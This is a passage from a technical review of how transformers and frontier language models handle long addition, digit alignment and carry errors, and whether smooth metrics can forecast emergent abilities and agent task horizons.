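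Cho and colleagues also proved that a one-layer transformer with two attention heads and coupled positions can add numbers whose length grows exponentially with the size of the vector that represents each token. In their experiments, six-layer networks did slightly worse than shallower ones, though they could represent the same solution. The researchers suspect that extra layers make it easier to learn a shortcut that works only for the training lengths.

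Both approaches reach further when the training numbers are longer:

| Longest numbers in training | Longest numbers handled with index hints | Longest numbers handled with position coupling |
|---|---|---|
| 10 digits | 10 digits | 70 digits |
| 20 digits | 25 digits | 135 digits |
| 30 digits | 45 digits | 200 digits |
| 40 digits | 100 digits | 200 digits |

The two columns use different standards of success, and the longest numbers the two groups tested here had 100 and 200 digits. In the index-hint experiments, training on more examples did not make up for training on shorter ones. The networks trained on numbers of up to ten digits had 120 million sums, four times as many as those trained on numbers of up to 40 digits.

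Theoretical work supports this. Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026), in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, find that making training examples longer can be exponentially more efficient than adding more of them. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) describes networks that handled 60 digits after training on 30, but for which extra data beyond a certain amount made little difference. It also notes that scaling laws, the formulas that relate a model's loss to its size and training data, fail to predict length generalisation. Forecasting performance from a smooth loss curve is therefore risky, because the loss on familiar lengths can be almost zero whether or not a network can add longer numbers.

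### Adding more numbers as well as longer ones

Column codes alone do not identify which number a digit belongs to, which matters when a network has to add more numbers than it did in training. In *Arithmetic Transformers Can Length-Generalize in Both Operand Length and Count*, Cho, Cha and colleagues (2024) therefore gave each digit a second code for the number it belongs to, and had the network write a running total after each addition. For 57 + 48 + 96, the network writes 0, 57, 105 and 201, with the digits reversed and padded with zeros.

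Each step then adds just two numbers, the last total and the next number in the question. The network trained on two to ten numbers of up to ten digits each. Its median exact match was at least 90% for up to 30 numbers of up to 30 digits each. Networks that used the same running totals but had FIRE position codes, or none, failed completely on 13 numbers of 13 digits. Writing down the steps wasn't enough if the network could not find the digits to add at each step.

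### Repeating the same layers

A looped transformer applies the same layers repeatedly, so it can take more steps before producing each token without more parameters. In *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization*, Fan, Du and colleagues (2024) extended the short-program idea to programs that repeat a step, and wrote such programs for addition, copying and parity (whether a string contains an odd number of ones). Their networks ran more loops on longer problems and handled longer inputs better than the other methods tested.

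McLeish and colleagues also used looping, together with input injection, which adds the original question back in at every layer. The combination raised accuracy on numbers longer than those in training, up to 100 digits, from 92.9% to 99.1%. But their networks already had Abacus embeddings, which lined up the columns.

In *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping*, Kuo, Chayti and colleagues (2026) tested looping without position codes. They trained networks to add binary numbers of fewer than 20 digits and tested them on 20 to 60 digits, with 32 seeds for each method. The networks differed in how many loops they ran during training. In one version, a small added component learned when to stop looping and was rewarded for a low loss on the answer.

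| Loops during training | Accuracy with the best number of loops | Accuracy with the method's own rule | Standard deviation between seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 20 | 34.2% | 17.8% | 7.4 points |
| One per digit | 22.1% | 14.3% | 9.9 points |
| One per digit, varied randomly by up to 5 | 30.9% | 29.6% | 5.9 points |
| Learned | 45.0% | 39.2% | 2.7 points |

The researchers used the correct answers to choose the best number of loops for the second column, so those scores show what the networks could do if given the best stopping point. The standard deviations also refer to those scores. Varying the number of loops made the exact stopping point matter less, and learned stopping improved both accuracy and consistency.

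Even so, with learned stopping, mean accuracy stayed at 90% or more only up to 30 digits. On a copying task, replacing one loop per symbol with learned stopping made the training runs much more alike but lowered accuracy from 68.7% to 43.2%. A method can therefore make runs consistent by leading them all to a poor solution.

### Learning from visible steps

The networks that add the longest numbers are not ordinary transformers. In *Exact Learning of Arithmetic with Differentiable Agents*, Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2025) trained a small network to work on an unlimited grid of cells. At each step, the network reads one cell, writes a symbol there and moves to a neighbouring cell. The training examples include what an expert program read, wrote and did next, but not its internal state.

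For decimal addition, the network had 8,900 parameters and was trained on 225 examples with numbers of at most three digits. The best network made no errors in tests on numbers of up to 2,450 digits, the length at which the graphics card ran out of memory. A sum of that length took about 12 million steps, which is close to 2 × 2,450², as we would expect if the network moves from one number to the other and back for every column. The network learns how to reach each column from the expert's movements, so it never has to calculate where the column is.

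The successor paper, *Differentiable Exact Learning* (2026), reports a model that could add numbers of up to 5,000 digits, the longest tested, after training on 250 decimal sums of at most three digits. Two standard kinds of recurrent network also generalized to very long numbers in binary arithmetic, so the result does not depend on one unusual design.

At each length, the 2026 test used ten random sums and every pair of numbers that each repeat a single digit, such as 444 + 777. The repeated-digit pairs are useful because the Neural GPU failed on similar regular patterns. But they contain no carry chains, because every column has the same digit sum, and the random sums contain only short ones. The test could therefore miss a network that loses a carry after 50 columns.

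The stronger evidence is a set of proofs. Papazov and colleagues extracted a simple table of rules from each trained network and proved that the rules do exactly what the expert program does, so the rules add any two numbers correctly, regardless of length or carries. The proof for the trained networks themselves also relies on assumptions about numerical stability, which the researchers checked by experiment.

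In *Rational Transductors*, Mohri (2026) gave a transformer a small memory that updates with each token. For addition, the memory only has to track the carry. After training on numbers of 10 to 40 digits, the model got every answer right on numbers of up to 1,000 digits, while a standard transformer scored zero at 100 digits. The model's results were almost the same across five seeds.

The task may have been easier than it sounds. The training sequences had as many tokens as the numbers had digits (10 to 40), which suggests that each token held both digits of a column. If so, the model did not have to line up the columns. If the test numbers were random, fewer than one sum in twenty had a carry that passed through four or more columns. The memory's weights can pass a carry on almost, but not exactly, unchanged. If each column kept 99% of the signal, about 37% would remain after 100 columns.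 A test on long carry chains would show whether this causes errors.

### What the designer has to know

These remedies are good evidence about what ordinary transformers lack. A network that fails on 11 digits can add 70-digit numbers with column codes, so trouble lining up digits must have been a large part of the problem. But the designer can supply these codes only because people already know that addition works in columns.

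| Remedy | What the designer supplies |
|---|---|
| Index hints, Abacus embeddings, position coupling | which digits belong together |
| Running totals | how to split a long sum into short ones |
| One loop per digit | how the number of steps grows with length |
| Recorded steps on a grid | a complete working method |

The same limit applies to a design that handles its own tasks perfectly. In *Universal Transformers for Circuit Computations*, Ito, Puri and colleagues (2026) built a looped transformer with only 280 parameters that evaluates true-or-false formulas. Larger versions do arithmetic that keeps only the last digit, and list operations such as finding the maximum. The team trained the networks on expressions with one or two levels of brackets, and the networks got every test expression right at 3 to 30 levels. An ordinary looped transformer's accuracy fell towards chance at three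 levels.

The network counts brackets to find the innermost expressions, evaluates those and repeats, so it needs brackets around every operation. Ito and colleagues acknowledge that it does not directly support long addition with carries, and that without the brackets it would have to infer the structure itself.

Some remedies carry over to other tasks. McLeish and colleagues also used Abacus embeddings for multiplication and sorting, where the position of each digit matters too. But when the task is writing a program or answering a question about a long report, nobody can label in advance which words belong together. Methods that need no such labels, such as FIRE, random position numbers and learned stopping, are easier to apply to these tasks, but they generalized less well to longer sums in the addition experiments. Without index hints, FIRE did poorly even on 40-digit sums, a length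 it had trained on, and learned stopping was reliable only up to about one and a half times the training length.

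## Addition errors in frontier language models

Commercial language models also get worse at addition as the numbers get longer. In February 2026, Google researchers published *AI-rithmetic*, a test of Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemma 3 27B, and Gemini 2.5 Pro with and without the ability to run code. These models came out in 2024 or 2025, and newer ones have since replaced them.

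For each length from 1 to 100 digits, the researchers drew 100 random pairs of numbers of that length, so each model had 10,000 sums to do. The prompt was "What is A + B? Write just the answer." Other prompts did not noticeably improve the scores. The marking was lenient, so a reply that gave the right number and then a wrong one still counted as correct.

Without code execution, every model's accuracy fell well below 100% as the numbers grew, and most models made a fair number of errors at 20 digits. GPT-5 stayed above roughly 70% at every length. With code execution, Gemini 2.5 Pro usually wrote a short Python script and did much better. It still made some errors because it sometimes didn't use the tool or miscopied the tool's answer.

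### Misaligned numbers and close carries

Two kinds of mistake account for most of the wrong answers. One is misalignment, in which the model adds digits from the wrong columns. For example, the correct answer to 555555 + 123456 is 679011, but shifting the first number one place to the left gives 5555550 + 123456 = 5679006. The researchers counted an answer as misaligned if its first six digits matched a sum with a shift of up to ten places in either direction. They checked only these digits because models tend to make further mistakes as they go on. A random answer would pass this test about 0.002% of the time.

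A close carry occurs in a column whose total, including any incoming carry, is 9 or 10, so a difference of one determines whether it carries. In 478 + 326, the tens column adds up to 7 + 2 + 1 = 10, and a model that misses the carry writes 7 instead of 8 in the hundreds column. In 471 + 326, the tens column adds up to 9, and a model that carries anyway writes 8 instead of 7 in the hundreds column. The researchers looked only at the leftmost wrong digit. If that digit were wrong at random, only about 2% of errors would look like close-carry errors.

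| Model | Share of errors that are misalignments or close carries | Digits per token | Most common misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.4% | 1 | 1 place |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 87.9% | up to 3 | 3 places |
| GPT-4o | 77.5% | up to 3 | 3 places |
| GPT-5 | 62.9% | up to 3 | varies, in both directions |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.4% | 1 | 1 place |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.6% | 1 | 1 place |

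Most of Claude Opus 4.1's errors were close carries, while those of Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 came mainly from misaligning the numbers. More than a third of GPT-5's errors fit neither description. Some models also produced runaway answers, occasionally thousands of digits long.

On sums of 40 to 80 digits, the edit distances between wrong answers and correct ones were bimodal for most models. Close-carry errors usually changed only a few digits, while misalignments made most of the answer wrong.

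Misalignment is a problem for any account that treats digits separately. Suppose a model misaligns the digits in one of every ten 50-digit sums and gets the rest right. About a tenth of the digits in a misaligned answer are right by chance, so digit accuracy is 91% and exact match is 90%. The formula p^L, where p is digit accuracy and L is the number of digits, would predict an exact match below 1%. If the model learned to align numbers reliably, both scores would rise together, so digit accuracy would not show progress any earlier than exact match.

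### Errors that follow the tokens

GPT-5 was more accurate when the numbers' length was a multiple of three, so its three-digit tokens divided them evenly. *AI-rithmetic* reports the same three-digit pattern in the misalignment rates of GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1, which also appear to group digits in threes. It found no such pattern in the Gemini and Gemma models, which use one token per digit.

The size of the shifts also suggests that tokenization contributes to the errors. Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-4o most often misaligned numbers by three places, and the Gemini and Gemma models by one, which is the length of one token in each case. Small transformers make a similar mistake just past their training length, when they add digits next to the correct ones. But using one-digit tokens does not solve the problem, since the models that use them tended to misalign numbers more often overall. These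 models have to align 100 tokens in a 100-digit number, compared with 34 for a model that groups digits in threes.

In *Tokenization counts*, Singh and Strouse (2024) changed the digit grouping directly. They gave the March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 sums of seven- to nine-digit numbers, preceded by eight solved examples. Adding commas forced the tokenizer to group the digits from the right.

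| | Without commas | With commas |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens of the first number | 830, 208, 0 | 8, 302, 080 |
| Tokens of the second number | 352, 945, 6 | 3, 529, 456 |
| Tokens of the answer | 118, 315, 36 | 11, 831, 536 |
| GPT-3.5 accuracy on all the sums | 75.6% | 97.8% |
| GPT-4 accuracy on all the sums | 84.4% | 98.9% |

Without commas, the tokens of an answer with one more digit than the numbers being added don't line up with the tokens of the question. Other separators, such as #, worked about as well as commas, so the improvement did not come from making the numbers look familiar. Separators that kept the left-to-right grouping did not help, so the extra tokens were not the cause either.

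In a larger set of sums written without commas, GPT-3.5 got only 8.25% right when the answer had more digits than either number. Apart from a few malformed replies, its wrong answers to these sums always had the first three digits right and the fourth wrong. Accuracy showed no clear link with the number of carries. But in the other sums, nearly all the errors were off by one in the last digit of a token, where a carry has to cross from one token to the next.

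The effect was much weaker in the June 2023 version of GPT-4, but became stronger again in GPT-4 Turbo that November. Singh and Strouse suggest that larger models can partly overcome an awkward grouping.

The short token left over at the end of each number is a more likely cause of the repeating pattern in GPT-5's errors across number lengths than the extra digit in some answers. When two random numbers have the same length, their sum has an extra digit about 60% of the time, whatever that length is, so the resulting mismatch should hurt all lengths about equally and does not explain the pattern.

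### Whether the errors are independent

The Google researchers also tested whether a model's close-carry errors are independent. If they are, and the model has the same chance p of an error at each close carry, it gets n of them all right with probability (1 − p)^n. With p = 5% and n = 15, that is 46%. The formula resembles the one for whole answers, but here p is the chance of an error and n counts only close carries, which are about one column in five.

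For this test, *AI-rithmetic* uses only sums with exactly 15 close carries and only answers that were correct or had a close-carry error. These sums are typically about 75 digits long. The researchers chose p to match each model's overall error rate on them, which guaranteed that the total would fit, so they tested the position of the first error. If errors are independent, the first error falls at the leftmost close carry with probability p, at the next with probability p(1 − p), at the one after that with probability p(1 − p)², and so on.

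Gemma 3 27B matched this pattern well, and most other models matched it roughly. Several models made fewer errors than predicted at the last close carry, near the units. GPT-5 made too few close-carry errors to test the prediction well. Because n was always 15, the test also does not show whether accuracy falls as (1 − p)^n when a sum has more close carries.

The 2025 tests in *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* varied the length of the sums, with ten sums in each prompt and no tools allowed. Half the answers were right at about 344 digits for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 244 for Claude Sonnet 4, 79 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 73 for Grok 4. A constant error rate per digit did not fit any model's results. With a constant rate, Gemini 2.5 Pro would have scored 71% at 172 digits and 25% at 688. The models' actual accuracy stayed higher than a constant rate predicts on short sums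 and then fell faster.

The researchers take this as evidence that errors at different digits affect each other. But the curves would look the same if errors within a sum were independent and the chance of an error in each column rose with the length of the sum. The results are therefore compatible with those of the close-carry test, which used sums of similar length and excluded misalignments.

The two studies' results differ on how well Gemini 2.5 Pro adds. In the Google tests, the model misaligned more than a thousand of its 10,000 sums, although none had numbers longer than 100 digits. The studies may differ because they used different prompts or because the model reasoned for different amounts before answering.

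### Looking ahead when there are more than two numbers

Baeumel and colleagues, who proposed that small open models look only one column ahead, also tested sums of up to 11 three-digit numbers. Carries can be larger in these sums, ranging from 0 to 3 when there are four numbers. In 186 + 261 + 198 + 256 = 901, the tens digits add up to 28, so the tens column carries 3 if it receives at least 2 from the units and carries 2 otherwise. A model that ignores the units cannot determine whether the answer begins with 8 or 9.

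This uncertainty arises whenever the four tens digits add up to a number ending in 7, 8 or 9, which happens in 30% of random sums. With two numbers, the uncertainty arises in 10% of sums. With four numbers, a model that guessed in these cases would get the first digit right 85% of the time. Baeumel and colleagues put this at 87.8%, again treating all digit totals as equally likely. The first-digit accuracy of Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B fell roughly as the explanation predicts, though both models did somewhat worse than predicted with eight or more numbers. The researchers did not test whether larger models look further ahead.

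Limited lookahead can explain only some of the close-carry errors in frontier models. A column can total 10 because its digits add up to 9 and it receives a carry, or because its digits add up to 10. In the second case, the column always produces a carry, so a model can get it right without using the columns to the right. Nor does a model need those columns to tell that digits adding up to 8 won't produce a carry, even when they receive one and total 9. These easier cases make up nearly half of all close carries. The Google researchers counted them together with the rest, but separate counts would show how many of the errors come from limited lookahead.

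### Changing the notation

In *Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Addition?* (2025), Yan, Lu and colleagues replaced each digit in numbers of up to 20 digits with an arbitrary symbol, such as Y for 7. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy fell from 99.8% to 7.5%, GPT-4o's from 93.4% to 9.6% and DeepSeek-V3's from 98.9% to 16.1%. Yan and colleagues conclude that the models match familiar patterns instead of applying a rule.

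The new symbols also make the task longer, because a pretrained model has to translate them into familiar digits, add the numbers and translate the answer back. A toy network trained from scratch has no familiar digits to translate into. Written reasoning helped with the translated sums. The score for carrying fell from 22% to 0.25% in the ordinary Llama 3.1 8B, but only from 44% to 35% in a version trained on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1. Another language model assigned these scores, so they are less certain than exact-match scores.

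Yan and colleagues also tested whether models give the same answer when the two numbers are swapped. Qwen2.5-7B got A + B right but B + A wrong for 7,442 of 50,000 pairs. Given its overall accuracy of 83%, we would expect about 7,000 such pairs if errors in the two orders were unrelated. Swapping the numbers therefore works almost like a new attempt at the sum, and the result is little evidence of whether the model has learned that order doesn't matter.

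The paper's third argument is that a model with a general rule should never do better on longer numbers than on shorter ones. GPT-5's three-digit error pattern makes this doubtful, because the way the tokenizer splits numbers can make a nine-digit number easier than an eight-digit one, even if the model uses the same method for both.

### Written reasoning and newer models

*Numeracy in Large Language Models* (Ni, 2026) tested newer models on 44 number tasks. Only some involve addition, so the scores are not comparable with those above.

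| Model | Whole answers right, shorter inputs | Whole answers right, longer inputs | Digits right, longer inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 76.6% | 40.2% | 65.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82.2% | 50.0% | 62.0% |
| Gemini 3, minimal reasoning | 92.5% | 63.4% | not given |
| Gemini 3, high reasoning | 86.4% | 85.0% | not given |

With more reasoning, Gemini 3 did much better on longer inputs but slightly worse on shorter ones, and it used about 21 times as many tokens. On longer inputs, Claude Opus 4.6 got more whole answers right than GPT-5.4 but fewer digits, so digit accuracy did not predict which of the two models would give more correct answers.

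Carries and digit alignment cause trouble in both toy networks and frontier models, and better internal representations of numbers do not necessarily solve the problem. Barman and colleagues found that a one-billion-parameter Llama model represented numbers better after further training on arithmetic, but its exact-match accuracy still collapsed on longer sums. They acknowledge that their tests do not fully separate trouble reading longer numbers from trouble adding them.

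When a toy network makes an addition error, researchers can look for the cause in its design, notation and training. With a commercial model, the cause may also be the tokenizer, the wording of the prompt, the amount of reasoning the model writes before answering, or a failure to use a tool. Researchers can't separate these causes using a single accuracy figure.

Failure at long sums is also a poor guide to a model's general ability. GPT-5 proved 17% of the graduate-level problems in *FormalProofBench* (2026) and Claude Opus 4.5 proved 33.5%, with every proof checked by computer. *AI-rithmetic* notes that mathematicians already use such models in research. In 2025, for example, GPT-5.2 solved an open problem from a 2022 conference on learning theory.

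## Whether smooth scores on addition predict scores on real tasks

On addition, digit accuracy often rises gradually while exact match jumps, and some researchers hope to forecast other abilities from similarly gradual curves. They would find a measure that improves steadily, extend its curve to a larger model, and convert the result into the score that people care about. The conversion is easy on addition because exact match on an L-digit answer is roughly p^L, where p is digit accuracy. For most tasks nobody has such a formula, so researchers have to estimate the conversion from data.

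*Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) describes the two steps researchers usually follow to forecast a model's score on a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions. They first fit a curve relating a model's loss to the amount of computation used to train it. They then fit a second curve relating the benchmark score to the loss. Wei called it an open question whether this procedure can forecast abilities that small models lack.

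### What addition supplies

| | Adding two numbers | Writing a program |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | one | many |
| Steps | the same known steps every time | often unclear until someone has solved the task |
| Length | set by the numbers | depends on the approach |
| Partial credit | each correct digit is a correct part of the answer | one wrong character can stop the program, and a program that shares no line with the sample solution can be perfect |

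Without known steps and a fixed length, there is no p or L to put into the formula. Windows on Theory concludes from this that even if we could forecast a model's loss exactly, we might not know which tasks it would solve that a model trained with a tenth of the computation would not.

Most of the evidence comes from multiple-choice exams and mathematics problems with a single numerical answer. These are more like addition than most real work is, so forecasts that fail on them are unlikely to do better on tasks like writing a program.

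### Thresholds in the loss

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 language models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and tested them on 12 benchmarks. Models with the same average loss on the text got about the same scores, whatever their size or amount of training.

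Scores on eight benchmarks improved from the start as the loss fell. Scores on the other four stayed at chance until the loss reached about 2.2, then climbed gradually. Those four were the MMLU exam, a Chinese exam called C-Eval, and English and Chinese versions of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

All-or-nothing scoring may explain the flat start on the mathematics problems, which Du and colleagues scored only by exact match. It cannot explain the flat start on the exams, where the probability of the correct option also stayed at chance until the threshold. The Brier score improved earlier, but a model can improve it without learning any answers. Suppose a model gives the right option 25% and one wrong option 75%. Its Brier score, the sum of the squared errors over all four options, is 1.125. If the model spreads its probability evenly instead, the score improves to 0.75, although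 the right option still has 25%.

The threshold may instead mark the point at which models learn the answer format, which was the main difference between clusters in the MMLU seed experiment. But scores on RACE, a reading test with a similar format, improved from the start. Du and colleagues think the difference comes from how hard the questions are.

A forecaster can use a smooth loss curve to predict when a future model will reach a loss of 2.2, but nobody could have known from the earlier scores that 2.2 was the threshold. That threshold also may not apply to other models. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites evidence that loss tracks ability even across different architectures and tokenizers, but only if the training text stays the same. A developer who changes the text would have to find the threshold again.

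### Wrong options also gain probability

In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) investigated why multiple-choice scores are hard to forecast. They tested five model families on twelve benchmarks and measured how closely the score on each question followed training compute.

On a set of science questions, the log-probability of the right option among everything the model could have written had a correlation above 0.75 with computation for about 90% of the questions. The right option's share of the probability given to the listed options had a correlation that high for only 40% of the questions. Accuracy was even less closely correlated with computation. The other benchmarks showed similar patterns.

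An invented question shows how this can happen:

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the right option | 2% | 6% |
| Probability of the strongest wrong option | 1% | 9% |
| Probability of the other two options together | 1% | 5% |
| Right option's share of the four | 50% | 30% |
| Result | right | wrong |

The larger model gives the right option three times as much probability but now gets the question wrong. To forecast accuracy, researchers therefore have to forecast the probabilities of the wrong options too. The 2024 paper suggests that this may be possible, because the probabilities of right and wrong options tend to change together.

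These findings qualify the 2023 argument that jumps come from the choice of score. Switching to the Brier score removed the jumps in the LaMDA models' results, but in the 2024 experiment Brier scores correlated with computation no more strongly than the right option's share did. A curve without jumps can therefore still be hard to extend. However, these correlations are for single questions, and an average over thousands may be steadier because some of the swings cancel out.

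### How often forecasts work

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study of how loss on text relates to benchmark scores. Only 18 of the tasks (39%) followed a simple curve closely. On the other 28, as models improved on text, scores got worse, changed direction, scattered widely, showed no trend or suddenly rose.

The researchers also found that small changes in method could reverse a result. To compare models trained on different texts, they measured every model's loss on one common text. When they changed this text from web pages to computer code, a different training set ranked first on a test of conversational question answering. On a commonsense quiz, scores changed direction in one study but followed a clean curve in another, which used more answer options.

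The 39% figure partly reflects how researchers ran these studies. In one study, a set of yes-or-no questions seemed to have no trend because the models covered too narrow a range of losses. The trend was clearer in a study with a wider range. Lourie and colleagues acknowledge that better methods may make such forecasts more reliable.

Some later papers report better predictions. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) reports that a simple formula predicts benchmark accuracy directly from training computation. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trained a network to forecast a model's accuracy from its earlier accuracy and its losses on individual tokens. The network's average error on 66 tasks was 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for the usual S-shaped curves. The separate token losses help because averaging them hides information, as it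 does with the digits of a sum. But earlier accuracy is little help in forecasting if it has always been zero.

For that situation, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, made the questions easier and still required a correct final answer. They showed the model the beginning of a worked solution, or the whole solution with some words masked. In a third version, a stronger model influenced the choice of each token. Small models that had scored near zero then got some answers right, and their scores rose gradually as the hints grew. The researchers fitted one curve to the amount of training and the amount of help. In its simplest form it is

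score = σ(β₁C + β₂H + β₃)

where C is the logarithm of training computation, H is the hint level, and σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The full version adds a floor and a ceiling. Suppose that showing half the solution helps as much as a thousandfold increase in training. A small model's score with half the solution then forecasts the score, without hints, of a model trained with a thousand times as much computation.

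The researchers tested this on GSM8K with a family of models trained with between 3 × 10¹⁸ and 10²³ arithmetic operations. Without hints, scores stayed near zero up to about 10²² operations. They then forecast the largest model's score using only models trained with up to 10²⁰ operations and hints from a stronger model. The forecast was within three percentage points of the actual score, 25.9%, while an ordinary curve fitted to the same small models gave a forecast 13 points too low. Across several model families and three benchmarks, hints cut the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

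This is good evidence that researchers can sometimes forecast a score while it is still near zero. But the method, which resembles teacher forcing, needs worked solutions, and the most accurate forecast also needed a stronger model that could already do the task. The forecasts were also made after the models already existed. The main comparisons left out cases in which even the largest model scored zero, which are in an appendix instead. Those cases matter for early warnings because a false alarm would show up in them.

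### Smooth loss as an average over many skills

A model's loss on text can fall smoothly even if it learns each skill suddenly. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) propose in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* that language models learn a huge number of separate skills, called quanta. A model either has a skill or lacks it, and it learns the most frequently useful skills first.

Suppose the k-th skill helps on a share of the text proportional to k^−(α+1), where α is a positive constant. After a model has learned n skills, the loss it could still remove comes from all the skills it lacks, and adding these up gives approximately

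L_n − L_∞ ∝ n^−α

where L_n is the loss with n skills and L_∞ the loss with all of them. If each skill takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to model size, and the loss falls along the smooth curve that researchers observe. In the Pythia models, Michaud and colleagues measured an α of about 0.083, which means that a model ten times as large has a loss about 17% lower.

They first demonstrated the idea by training small networks on a toy task with 500 subtasks. Each subtask was to determine whether an odd number of three particular bits were 1, and some subtasks came up far more often than others. The loss on each subtask stayed flat and then dropped, at a different time for each, while the average loss fell smoothly. The losses on the individual digits of a sum follow the same pattern.

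Real text fits the hypothesis less well. Michaud and colleagues recorded the losses of Pythia models of different sizes on about ten million tokens. For some tokens the loss dropped at one particular size, but for most it fell at several sizes. They suggest that most tokens depend on many skills. That suggestion makes the hypothesis hard to test, because it lets the hypothesis explain both sudden and gradual curves. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that a smooth process might be a simpler explanation.

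Training networks from many random seeds at each size would be a better test. If a token depends on one skill, its losses should form two clusters, one for networks that have the skill and one for those that lack it. A continuous spread would count against the hypothesis.

Evidence that larger models replace their earlier skills instead of adding to them would also count against it, as would evidence that models learn at a different speed than it predicts. The simplest version predicts how fast loss should fall with more training steps, and *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the predicted fall is usually too slow. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) objects that researchers can identify the skills only afterwards, often cannot interpret them, and usually treat them as independent. Addition shows why independence is doubtful, because a network that cannot add a column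 gains little from knowing how to pass on a carry.

Researchers still use the hypothesis. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) uses it to explain why a design that can solve more kinds of synthetic tasks might also improve smoothly on ordinary text. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites work that split a language model's loss by type of example and found sudden improvements that did not show in the average loss.

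If the hypothesis is right, average loss indicates roughly how many skills a model has but not which ones. Michaud and colleagues suggest that researchers could forecast a skill by estimating how often it would help predict the training text. Researchers might also look inside the model. In *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025), networks gradually built internal features before they suddenly mastered a task. Such features could give warning of a new skill that no test score would, if researchers know what to look for.

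### Long tasks and constant failure rates

AI agents carry out long tasks in many steps, for example by reading files, changing code and running tests. The research organisation METR measures or estimates how long each of its test tasks takes a person, then finds the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that a very simple model fitted METR's results about as well as the curve METR had used. In this model, the agent has the same chance of failing in every minute that a person would need for the task. If it succeeds on half of all tasks of length h, then

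success rate on a task of length t = 0.5^(t/h)

This is the digit formula with minutes in place of digits. It predicts that the tasks an agent can complete 80% of the time are about a third as long as those it completes half the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in METR's data at the time, had a 50% length of 59 minutes, so the formula predicts an 80% length of 19 minutes, compared with METR's estimate of 15 minutes.

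Ord took the good fit as indirect evidence that a task consists of many parts, that failing one part means failing the whole task, and that agents recover poorly from mistakes. The last point does not follow from the fit. The table shows success rates on a 20-step task, assuming that errors are independent and that the agent can repair any error it catches without making new ones.

| Errors per step | None caught | 80% caught | 95% caught |
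|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 36% | 82% | 95% |
| 2.5% | 60% | 90% | 98% |

An agent that makes an error on 5% of steps and corrects none of them completes a 20-step task 0.95²⁰ = 36% of the time. If it catches and corrects 80% of its errors, only 1% of steps leave a lasting error, and its success rate rises to 0.99²⁰ = 82%. A researcher who scored only the first attempt at each step would measure 95% accuracy in both cases and could not tell which success rate to expect.

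An agent that catches 80% of its errors still has a constant failure rate, though a lower one, so the shape of the curve would not reveal the corrections. Digit scores on addition are easier to convert into whole-answer scores because a network that writes only the answer cannot revise a digit.

People did better on long tasks than a constant rate predicts. They succeeded about half the time at 1.5 hours and still more than 20% of the time at 12 hours. A constant rate would give 0.4% at 12 hours. (Ord gives 6.25%, but that is the prediction for six hours.)

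#### Later tests

In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant rate in favour of a curve with an extra parameter, k:

success rate = e^(−(t/s)^k)

Here s sets the time scale. The failure rate is constant if k is 1 and falls as the task goes on if k is below 1. The estimates of k were about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. The value of k matters most for high reliability. If an agent succeeds half the time on one-hour tasks, the task length at which it succeeds 99% of the time (its 99% length) is 52 seconds if k is 1 but only 3 seconds if k is 0.6. METR's curve fits the data slightly better than Ord's new one and gives a 99% length about 20 times as long. Ord therefore considers estimates of the 99% length deeply uncertain.

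Even the falling rate may come from mixing different tasks. Suppose half of all tasks are easy for an agent and half are hard, and its failure rate is constant on each kind. If it succeeds on 90% of easy one-hour tasks and 10% of hard ones, its overall success rate is 50%. On two-hour tasks it succeeds on 81% of easy ones and 1% of hard ones, or 41% overall, whereas a single constant failure rate would give 25%. The failure rate seems to fall over time only because the agent fails most of the hard tasks early.

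Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that METR's success curves cannot rule out this explanation, and uses repeated runs of the same task to learn more. If the failure rate is constant within each task, two successes at a one-hour task should be as likely as one success at a two-hour task (41% in the example). If two successes at the one-hour task are more common than one at the two-hour task, the failure rate rises during a task.

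In METR's public data, Zhao found no evidence that the rate falls within tasks. In the older of two data releases, the results for five leading models suggested that it rises. In the newer release, the result depended on whether METR had timed people on the tasks or estimated their times. These results assume that repeated runs are independent and that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length. An apparent rise could mean that errors build on one another, or that difficulty for an AI grows faster than the time people need. Researchers would have to test the same task at several lengths to separate these causes.

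Human time is an uneven measure of difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 METR tasks. Difficulty for the systems barely changed between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take 30, but rose steadily outside that range. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller advance than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Unlike the columns of a sum, which all follow the same rule, a minute of human work can contain one hard decision or ten easy ones.

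### Early warning and whole tasks

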